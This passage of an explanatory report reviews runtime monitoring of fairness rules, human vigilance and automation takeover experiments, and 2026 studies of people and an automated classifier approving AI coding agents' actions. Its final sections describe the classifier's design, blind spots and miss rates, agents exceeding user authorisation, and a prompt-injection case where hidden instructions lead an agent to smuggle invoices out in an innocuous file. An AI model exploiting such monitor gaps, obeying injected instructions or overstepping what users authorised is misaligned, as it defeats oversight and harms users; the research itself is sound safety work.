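*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) states the rule that inputs at most ε apart must produce outputs at most δ apart. Two runs can be enough to show that a program breaks this rule. If δ is 5 and two applicants at most ε apart receive 52 and 71 points, the program has broken the rule, and no later decision can change that. But a record without violations does not show that the program follows the rule for all inputs, because the next two applicants might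 reveal a violation. When the number of possible inputs is unlimited, this remains true after any finite number of runs.

Their tool, Clemont, keeps every past decision. After each new one, it lists all earlier inputs that were close to the new input but led to a distant output, so that human experts can examine them. Checking each decision took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds for models with more than 350 million parameters. Gupta and colleagues also found that training a model to be robust reduced violations but left a considerable number, which would have gone unnoticed without monitoring.

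Fairness between groups calls for statistics instead of matching pairs. COMPAS, a program used in American criminal justice, predicts whether a person will reoffend. One fairness rule, known as equalised odds, requires its error rates to be similar for Black and white people. Among those who do reoffend, for instance, the share rated high-risk may differ between the groups by at most ε:

|P(rated high-risk | group 1, reoffended) − P(rated high-risk | group 2, reoffended)| ≤ ε.

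A corresponding condition covers people who do not reoffend. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) explains that monitors built only from finite-state machines cannot check such rules. Its own monitors estimate the statistics and can raise warnings, but they cannot change a decision. A warning is less final than a verdict that the rule is broken, because the estimated gap can shrink as more decisions come in.

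*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that plots such gaps live and marks in red the periods when they exceed the limit. For COMPAS, it can take up to two years after each assessment to establish whether the person has reoffended. The monitor can therefore reveal a pattern while the program is still in use, but too late to help many of the people whose cases revealed it.

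Baumeister and colleagues also applied FairMon to a public EU database of online platforms' decisions to remove or restrict content. In December 2025, the Google Play Store automatically moderated over 90% of reported content in Italian and English. For German, the share often fell below 80% on weekdays and approached 100% at weekends. The researchers suggest that this pattern may reflect a shortage of fluent moderators, but it does not show that any decisions were wrong.

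Group-fairness monitors need only the system's inputs and outputs, plus later outcomes for some fairness rules. According to *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023), this makes them suitable for independent watchdogs, who often have no access to a company's code.

### When behaviour alone is not enough

Some rules require a matching run to exist. Under the EU's data protection law, organisations should collect only the data they need. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) turns this principle into a rule about programs. Suppose a lender's program asks for each applicant's income and marital status. For any two values of an input, such as "married" and "single", there must be some setting of the other inputs at which they lead to different outputs. If there is none, the program doesn't need to distinguish between those values, because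 the difference never affects its output.

If the lender's program ignores marital status, an inspector who tries both values at 10,000 different incomes will get the same decision each time. That looks suspicious, but the two values might still lead to different decisions at an income the inspector has not tried. If the range of possible incomes is unlimited, the inspector cannot prove the breach from behaviour alone. Reading the code could settle the question at once, because no line uses marital status.

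Stucki and colleagues combine the two sources of information in gray-box monitoring. A gray-box monitor records behaviour, as a black-box monitor does, but also uses partial knowledge of what the program can do. Theirs collects pairs of inputs from actual runs and passes them to a tool that analyses the code and tries to prove that no setting of the other inputs could make a difference. If the tool succeeds, the monitor reports that the rule is broken; otherwise it gives no verdict. Even with access to the code, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it obeys the rule, and if the possible inputs are unlimited, no finite set of runs can confirm that a program obeys it.

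Whether a monitor needs inside knowledge of the system depends on the form of the rule. To detect a breach of "no two runs may clash in this way", a monitor needs to see only the two runs that clash. A breach of "every run must have a partner" is harder to detect, because the partner may turn up later. Stucki and colleagues prove that for a large class of rules of this second kind, a black-box monitor can neither confirm the rule nor detect a breach. The exceptions are rules under which a run can always serve as its own partner, and rules that a single run can break.

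In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) offer a different way to supply the missing knowledge. In one example, a security rule requires that an outsider can never tell that a run began in a secret state. Every run must therefore look, from outside, like some run that began in a public state. The engineers give the monitor a generator, a function that produces all the runs that could begin in a public state and perhaps some that could not. If none of these runs matches what the outsider saw, the system has broken the rule. But if the generator omits a run that could begin in a public state, the monitor may report a breach that never happened.

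A monitor can sometimes compute every possible run that the observed run must be compared with. Suppose four people book theatre seats at the same moment, and the result must be the same as if the system had served them one at a time in some order. Four bookings have at most 24 orders, so the monitor can check them all without any knowledge of the booking software.

An overseer who can see only a program's outputs may be able to show that it discriminates between two similar people. Without access to the code, however, even close study of the outputs would not show that the program collects data it never uses.

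### A fairness monitor for an admissions officer

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) designed a monitor that needs no access to the code and does not rely only on revealing cases turning up. In their hypothetical example, a university employee called Unica oversees a program, P, that scores applicants for a PhD in computer science. P uses the ranking of the applicant's last university, their grade average and their standardised test result. Unica must reject applicants who score below a threshold unless she finds a problem with the score. Without help, she would have to check every case by hand.

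The monitor tests whether, for every actual applicant i and every possible applicant i′,

d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_in(i, i′)).

Here d_in measures how different the two applicants are, d_out measures how different their scores are, and f converts the difference between applicants into the largest acceptable difference between scores. Biewer and colleagues call this condition func-fairness. It is a version of func-cleanness, one of a family of tests for hidden software functions such as those in the diesel emissions scandal. Func-cleanness compares a program's behaviour with its behaviour on a set of standard inputs. Func-fairness compares real applicants with each other instead, because nobody can say what a standard applicant is.

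#### The search

After P has scored an applicant, the monitor invents similar applicants and has P score them as well. For each one it calculates a fairness score,

F = f(d_in) − d_out,

which is negative if the gap between the two results is larger than f allows. The monitor looks for the lowest fairness score it can find. It starts from the actual applicant and repeatedly proposes a new hypothetical one. If the new one has a lower fairness score, the search continues from there. If the score is higher, the search sometimes moves there anyway, with a probability that falls as the increase grows, so that it does not get stuck among unpromising candidates. When the time runs out, the monitor shows Unica the lowest fairness score and the hypothetical applicant who produced it.

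Alexa is one of the applicants in the paper, but the numbers in this example are invented. P gives her 52 points out of 100, and the threshold is 60. Distances between applicants range from 0 to 1, and the university has chosen f(d) = 1 + 400d.

| Hypothetical applicant | Distance from Alexa | Points from P | Gap allowed | Actual gap | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly lower test result | 0.01 | 51 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
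| Slightly higher grade average | 0.02 | 55 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| University one place lower in the ranking | 0.01 | 71 | 5 | 19 | −14 |

The last applicant would pass the threshold despite coming from a slightly lower-ranked university. To make cases comparable, the monitor divides the fairness score by the allowed gap, which gives −14/5 = −2.8. The actual gap is therefore 3.8 times the allowed gap.

An earlier definition of individual fairness used a fixed ratio L instead of f, so the permitted gap was always L × d_in. Biewer and colleagues show the drawback with a toy hiring program whose scores run from 0 to 1. Two candidates at a distance of 0.0045 receive 0.53 and 0.50, a small gap that they consider acceptable. Allowing it requires an L of about 6.7, but that also permits a gap of 0.21 between candidates at a distance of 0.0313, so a modified program with a gap of 0.18 there would pass too.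 Their f allows gaps of about 0.037 at the first distance and 0.126 at the second, so it flags only the 0.18 gap.

#### What Unica does with the result

In the paper's story, 4,096 people apply and the monitor flags three of them. Unica compares Alexa with her hypothetical counterpart and finds that they differ only in their university. She then discovers that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike those at the counterpart's. The monitor has led her to a possible case of racial discrimination.

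John has an average score, but his counterpart scores much lower. Unica sees that he has a grade average of 1.8, 13% in the test and a degree from an infamous online university, and she rejects him. Eugene has a top score, and his counterpart has only an average one. She suspects that P rated him too highly, but he would have passed the threshold anyway, so the outcome stays the same.

The same kind of alarm thus leads to three different responses. A negative fairness score means two results do not fit together, but it does not show which is wrong or whether the difference is justified. If the monitor flags many applicants or a worrying pattern, Biewer and colleagues want Unica to stop using P until someone finds out why.

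#### Real applicants or invented ones?

Clemont compares only real people. Biewer and colleagues object that Alexa's protection would then depend on whether a suitable counterpart happened to apply in the same year. Gupta and colleagues see an advantage in ignoring inputs that never occur, since a program that would treat two imaginary people inconsistently may never harm anyone.

The invented applicants seem more useful for an overseer like Unica, because she has to decide about Alexa before a suitable real applicant appears for comparison. Some invented applicants will be implausible, but a competent person can dismiss those. The approach requires permission to run P many times on invented data, so a watchdog that has only a list of past decisions cannot use it.

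#### The limits of the monitor

Biewer and colleagues describe the choice of distances as an open problem. Someone has to decide whether one place in a university ranking counts for as much as one point in a test, and how large a gap in the results is tolerable. With f(d) = 1 + 2,000d, the monitor would not flag Alexa's case even if her counterpart scored up to 21 points more or less than she does. The choice is partly moral, and Biewer and colleagues assign responsibility for it to authorities and certifiers as well as to developers.

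The monitor also detects only unfairness that P introduces. If a teacher marked Alexa down out of prejudice, P receives a grade that is already unfair, and the monitor treats that grade as accurate. The monitor does not test for unfairness between groups, although Biewer and colleagues suggest that a statistical analysis of its logs could show whether it flags some groups more often.

If the monitor finds nothing, P may still have treated an applicant unfairly, because the search may have run out of time. Biewer and colleagues warn that a poorly designed display could lead overseers to trust P too much. They also suggest restricting access to the results, because applicants could use the invented counterparts to learn how to improve their scores. They do not claim that the monitor is ready for real admissions.

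### The probe effect

Instrumentation can change the behaviour it is supposed to record. Suppose one part of a payment program saves a new approval after three milliseconds, but another part checks for it after two, so the program wrongly rejects the payment. An engineer adds code that logs each check, which delays the check by two milliseconds. The check now happens after the approval is saved, and the fault disappears while the logging code is in place.

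This is called the probe effect. Programmers call a fault that disappears or changes when examined a heisenbug. Orthlieb (1994), quoting a dictionary of hacker slang, traces the name to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Delays can also expose existing faults that rarely appear, and testers sometimes add delays for that purpose.

The effect matters most for rules about time. If an agent normally answers in 9.9 seconds and logging adds 0.2 seconds, the monitor will report breaches of a ten-second deadline that the logging caused. Human checkpoints have a similar effect, since prices or stock may change while an agent waits for approval. But a program like P that computes a score from a fixed file gives the same result however long it takes.

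Engineers can reduce the effect of instrumentation on timing by recording events with separate hardware, or by logging only the order of events and replaying the run later for a closer look. They can also leave the instrumentation on permanently. It still affects the timing, but the system in use then behaves like the one they tested.

### Proofs about monitors and evidence about people

A proof covers every possible run, which no experiment can do, but it is only as good as its definitions. Aceto and colleagues found serious errors in frequently cited definitions of monitorability, and Amara and colleagues had to correct the definition of a standard logic in their earlier paper. Amjad and colleagues had a computer check all their proofs, which protects against mistakes in the reasoning but not against a rule that fails to capture what its author meant. Baumeister and colleagues report that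 writing fairness rules in their earlier notation was error-prone even for experts. Their new notation shortened the COMPAS rule from 30 lines to 13. They expect this to let non-experts write such rules, but they support this with shorter examples, not a user test.

The impossibility results apply to human overseers more fully than the guarantees do. Nobody, however experienced, can confirm from a finite trace that an agent will answer every future request. But a proof that a monitor will flag every late answer does not guarantee that the overseer will notice the alarm, understand it or act on it. Biewer and colleagues expect their monitor to make overseers more aware of unfair results and better at judging when to trust a program. They planned to test this by having people make hiring decisions with and without the monitor.

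## Experiments on watching automation and taking over from it

An alarm helps only if the overseer notices it, understands it and can still respond. Psychologists have tested these abilities in the laboratory since the 1940s. The first experiments were designed with radar operators in mind, and later ones used simulated cockpits and cars.

### The clock test

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, wanted to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. Their work looked easy, but they became less alert as it went on. Mackworth built a "Clock Test" to study the problem, as Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps, and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance.

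In the results that Mackworth published in 1948, people detected about ten percentage points fewer of the double jumps after the first half hour of a two-hour session, and they did not recover, even though anyone paying attention could see the jumps. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. It was moderate, since people still caught most of the jumps, but it came after only half an hour, and almost any real shift lasts longer than that.

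### Automation that seems reliable

Mackworth's participants only had to watch, but many people who oversee automation have other work to do at the same time. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people supervised automation in a simulated flight. The earlier *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail a similar experiment with 24 participants.

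Each participant did three jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to keep the levels steady, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge drifted out of position. The computer usually detected and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drift and press a key.

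For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of these people, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between those two levels from block to block.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, people whose computer varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low in the group with constant reliability. The variable-reliability group was no slower to respond and did no worse at steering or managing fuel, so its better detection did not come from neglecting the other tasks.

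The number of failures does not explain the gap either. Over the first ten blocks, the better of the two constant computers missed 20 faults, the worse one missed 70, and the varying computer missed 45. Yet how well people supervised the two constant computers did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate effect of the failure rate, but the effect of constancy was large enough to show up clearly.

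Parasuraman and colleagues call the problem complacency. In their explanation, people who see automation behave the same way repeatedly decide early how good it is and stop questioning it. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the computer's fault detection. The people used to constant reliability then improved, but they still missed more faults than the others.

The 1993 paper gives a reason to doubt that "complacency" is a character flaw. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability varied. The lapses therefore came from how people divided their attention. In the detailed experiment, the experimenters encouraged this division by telling participants to focus on steering and fuel while also supervising the computer. Many overseers get the same mixed message at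 work, including people who answer an AI agent's permission prompts while doing something else.

### Losing track of the situation

An overseer who notices a failure still has to work out what is going on. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, defines situation awareness as perceiving what is in one's surroundings, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends choices. When the program failed, those who had depended on it took longer to decide for themselves. They still knew the basic facts but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively making decisions to passively receiving them. An organisation could easily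 overlook this loss, because an overseer who can read out every value on the screen appears well informed.

In a later experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people shared a control task with a computer at various levels of automation. In results on ten such levels, Endsley reports that people performed better in normal operation when the computer carried out the actions, and worse when it helped them think up strategies. After a failure, they recovered most slowly if they had been queuing tasks for the computer in advance. Someone who gives an AI agent a long list of jobs and turns to other work is in much the same position.

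### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had anticipated much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper discusses industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, and concludes that automation gives operators a task that only someone actively running the process could do.

The argument starts from the premise that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators whatever nobody knows how to automate. Operators therefore get an arbitrary collection of tasks, including emergencies. When they have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual. The premise is a claim about engineering practice, and laboratory experiments cannot test it because the experimenter decides which tasks to leave to the participants.

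Bainbridge argues that operators cannot watch for the moment when they are needed. Citing Mackworth, she writes that "even a highly motivated human being" cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly changes. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Having operators write down the readings does not solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

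The experiments support a weaker version of Bainbridge's premise. Mackworth's participants got worse at detecting signals but still detected some, and Parasuraman's participants watched the gauges well when they had no other task. But a computer that misses a fault every few minutes is a poor model of a plant that fails once a year, so good detection in the laboratory does not refute Bainbridge.

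Even an operator who notices a fault may lack an up-to-date picture of the process. People who control a plant by hand build this picture from their own predictions and decisions. Bainbridge observes that they may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over an automated plant gets no such preparation. Endsley and Kiris measured slow decisions after their program failed, which is good evidence that people who take over can lack an up-to-date picture.

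The remaining premise is that operators lose manual skills they do not use and find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. Experienced people can rely on what they learned before automation arrived, but the next generation will never have learned it. Sessions of an hour or two are too short to test this premise. In a separate 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues automated a task for ten minutes at a time and found no lasting drop in performance when people took it back, but ten minutes is too short to expect a skill to fade. A proper test requires field evidence on people who have worked with automation for months or years.

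Bainbridge argues that if a computer makes a decision because it is faster than a person and can weigh more factors, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and practice would not solve this problem.

The argument is weaker for some systems than for others. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when shutting down is simple and cheap. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. The worst case is a process like flying an aircraft, which someone has to stabilise because it can't be switched off. Operators of such a process may need more training when failures are rarer, because the job gives them less practice.

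### Taking over a car

Cars are convenient for studying takeovers because researchers can measure when the driver first brakes or steers. With partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button to take control. The 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds.

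Many of the studies compared two conditions directly. The table gives the average differences in mean takeover time.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 s slower |
| Doing a visual task hands-free, compared with no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Having more time available, compared with less | 1.35 s slower |
| Taking over for the second time, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
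| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Hearing or feeling the request, compared with only seeing it | 1.41 s faster |

The last of these is based on five or fewer studies for each type of signal. The effect of available time shows that takeover time reflects willingness as well as ability, since people respond later when they have more time. The slowest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it does not show that they needed 20 seconds.

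It would also be wrong to treat 2.72 seconds as a safe allowance for taking over. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the analysis used mean times, so individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from these outliers. The analysis also covered only how soon drivers acted, not how well.

#### From first response to safe control

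In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They define the start of a takeover as the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify by a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. The steering threshold therefore marks when a driver responds, which is before the driver has avoided any hazard.

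Liang and colleagues compared drivers' response times with the warning times that experimenters recommended. On average, drivers responded after 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning left them another 6 seconds. In one experiment they describe, drivers needed at least four seconds after their first response for the collision rate to stay within the researchers' limit. An organisation that applies the timing condition only to the first response leaves out most of the time needed to act.

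More warning does not always help, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, and beyond a certain point extra time does little to improve safety. Liang and colleagues propose adjusting the warning to the driver and the situation, but this requires the car to predict how long a particular driver will take.

Situation awareness, or knowing what is happening on the road, may be necessary for a good takeover, but it does not guarantee one. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) summarises research in which drivers with better situation awareness put their hands back on the wheel sooner. However, they did not always take over sooner, especially in complex situations, and their braking and steering were not necessarily better. Mental load and stress seemed to matter more. *Highly automated driving*, a study from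 December 2025, identified working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, as the main predictor of whether drivers avoided a collision.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, looked for the same delay on real roads. They collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. After excluding planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, they had 6,206 events. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing in on the vehicle in front when the automation switched off.

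For those events, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to collide if both kept their current speeds. In 78.5% of cases, the lowest value was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

The result shows that danger can keep growing after a person has taken control, so a safety assessment should continue past that moment. The result does not prove that the handover made driving more dangerous, because the gap was already shrinking and nobody knows what the automation would have done if the driver had left it on.

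#### What the driver was doing

Reading or watching a video might slow a takeover because it occupies the driver's eyes, mind or hands. The analysis by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the hands matter most. A handheld device added over a second to takeover time, while a visual task on a fixed screen added less than a third of a second. Even so, a fixed screen can keep a driver from noticing a danger for which the car issues no takeover request. The safety driver in the fatal Tempe crash of 2018, who had been looking at a phone, received no timely request.

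Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, tested 18 drivers in a simulator on motorways and city streets while they listened to music, watched entertainment videos or summarised news aloud. City driving slowed takeovers by about 0.68 standard deviations compared with motorway driving. Compared with listening to music, summarising news slowed takeovers by 0.50 standard deviations and watching videos by 0.33.

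The difference between news and videos was only 0.09, and in the city, drivers were slowest after watching videos. Liu and colleagues nevertheless say the news task caused the longest delays. Participants did find it the most distracting, but each comparison includes only 12 or 13 drivers with valid data. The experiment gives reasonable grounds for being stricter about side tasks in cities, but not for ranking two demanding tasks.

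### Which remedies work?

Mackworth also found that people's detection did not decline when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. An organisation that copied this schedule would need two overseers for every post. Overseers also need time to build up a picture of the process, as Bainbridge pointed out, and one who needs 15 to 30 minutes would spend much of each half hour catching up. Short shifts seem best suited to work like the clock test, where the watcher does not need to know what happened earlier.

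Organisations could also keep overseers alert by planting failures for them to find. Bainbridge thought artificially increasing the computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system. In the complacency experiment, a higher failure rate alone did not make people more watchful. Those supervising a computer that missed seven faults per block did no better than those whose computer missed two, whereas varying the rate did improve watchfulness. This suggests that planted failures should arrive at a changing rate, but the experiment did not test that directly, because its participants were dealing with failures of the automation itself, not drills.

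More direct evidence supports returning the task to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people supervise an automated engine display in a similar flight simulation over three 30-minute sessions. Participants were poor at detecting failures for the first 40 minutes. Some then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they detected significantly more of its failures than people who had supervised it throughout.

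Such a return to manual control need not disrupt the work. In the 1992 experiment on ten-minute periods of automation, three groups of young adults alternated between performing all three flight tasks and having one of them automated. A fourth group, for comparison, had no flight task automated and did an unrelated task during those periods. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when the automated task returned to manual control, but each group had only six people, so the experiment could have missed a small loss. When supervising a task they had just handed over, participants reported half of the automation's deviations in steering but only a quarter of those in fuel management, the most complex task.

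Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. This might help with attention and skill, although the experiments measured only the short-term benefit. It also works only for tasks that a person can do, such as a recruiter scoring some applications by hand each morning, and not for sending orders at the speed of a trading program.

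Designers can instead keep the overseer partly involved throughout, for instance by having the computer carry out actions that the person chooses. This is meant to preserve situation awareness and skill without giving up the benefits of automation. But in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch describe the evidence as limited and somewhat mixed. Sharing a task can also add work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which the whole system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operator still made every decision and had to check the computer too.

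The best-measured ways to help drivers take over faster are practice and a takeover request they can hear or feel. Each shortened the mean takeover time by a second or more. But these gains depend on the car detecting that the driver needs to take over. If it doesn't, it issues no request, and the driver must again watch for a rare signal.

### Are the experiments too artificial?

Critics of laboratory research on vigilance object that its tasks are duller than real work and its signals more artificial. A double jump of a pointer, for example, means nothing to the person watching, and missing it does no harm. A real operator knows the equipment, has some idea of when to expect trouble and may have a strong motive to prevent it.

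Data from real roads partly support the objection. Most takeover experiments begin with a request from the car, but in 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering that Wang and Zhou analysed, drivers began to act before the automation switched off. Many were evidently responding to the traffic or to the car's behaviour, which a test that only measures reactions to a beep would miss. However, the recordings leave out drivers who should have intervened but never did, because there was no takeover to record.

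Response times may also differ between simulators and real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. The drivers and situations also differed, so the simulators may not explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator realism, but only 5 of their 129 studies used a real car.

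Researchers have also found the vigilance decrement in tasks much closer to real jobs, including detecting cyber intrusions, operating semi-automated trains and controlling industrial processes. Mackworth's test began with a practical problem among radar operators. People can also perform better in artificial experiments than they would on the job, because they know they are being tested, they go home after a few hours, and the failures come often. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still limit performance with automation that is between 99% and 100% reliable, which is far more reliable than any they tested.

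The causes of missed failures found in laboratory experiments are more likely to carry over to real work than the detection rates measured there. Because experimenters control the conditions, they could show that people with other tasks detect fewer failures when the automation's reliability is constant, which would be very hard to establish from accident reports. But an 80% detection rate among people who expect a failure every few minutes is weak evidence of how well an overseer who has not seen one all year would detect a failure.

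## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

Unlike a drifting gauge, which looks much the same each time, an AI agent can go wrong in a new way with every command it runs. The person supervising it has to read and judge what it proposes or has produced, sometimes dozens of times an hour. Several experiments from 2026 measured how well people do this, but they support conflicting conclusions about whether people should still approve an agent's routine actions.

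### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports the largest of these experiments. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, had by default shown a permission prompt before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic wanted to know whether an automated check could do at least as well as the people who read these prompts.

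Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew the study was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of a single permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran even if approved.

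Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the other figures in the table can be found by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

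Adding the testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The fall resembles the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's clock test, though it is proportionally much steeper. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can explain only part of the problem, since even early in a session testers let through about five in six dangerous commands.

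### How the classifier works

Auto mode uses a classifier, a language model that labels an agent's actions as allowed or blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version than the one in the August announcement.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Without a check, the agent can read and search files, which changes nothing, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later with version-control software. Users can also write narrow rules that always allow certain commands. The classifier checks everything else, including most commands, requests to websites and changes to files outside the project.

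A model checks each action in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again and reasons step by step, which clears most false alarms. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also clears some dangerous actions. On 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

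The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent reads. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the classifier's decision, and hostile instructions on a web page do not reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also lacks some context. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

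The classifier is instructed to check whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action would help with the task. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise an agent to delete versions of the code from a shared server. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system asks the user what to do.

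In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to tidy up proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate on such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found some of these cases because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch an agent that goes too far. The article calls the classifier "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

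Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. When the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding work, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% before the changes to 7% after them. These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, so neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary use.

### Would people be more careful with their own work?

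The testers were not risking anything of their own, so they had less reason to read a command than someone whose own database is at risk. Knowing about the evaluation may have made them more attentive, as in the older laboratory experiments. The experiment had no comparison group working on their own projects, so it cannot show how much the low stakes reduced detection. However, Claude Code users also approve nearly all prompts in everyday work, so the habit of approving is not limited to the experiment.

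Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in the experiment. This makes the detection rates hard to interpret, because a check that blocks everything would catch every dangerous command. The 0.4% rate on employees' actions suggests that auto mode blocks far less than everything, but that rate comes from an earlier version and different commands. Anthropic also makes the product and used the result to justify changing its default setting, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points among more than a thousand people is too large to be due to chance.

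The commands were also obviously dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that uninformative permission prompts contributed to 31 of them. These prompts show a command but not its effect. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but it runs whatever code the file contains. Anthropic's experiment does not measure how often people or auto mode would catch such a command. The classifier can evaluate the script's contents if the agent wrote it, but it does not receive the contents of a file that the agent has only read.

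### Dangers that the prompt does not show

Sometimes a person cannot judge an action even from a full description of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows what the agent put in the file several steps earlier would find the request alarming.

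The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four kinds of permission prompt. Each person judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
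| Also the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

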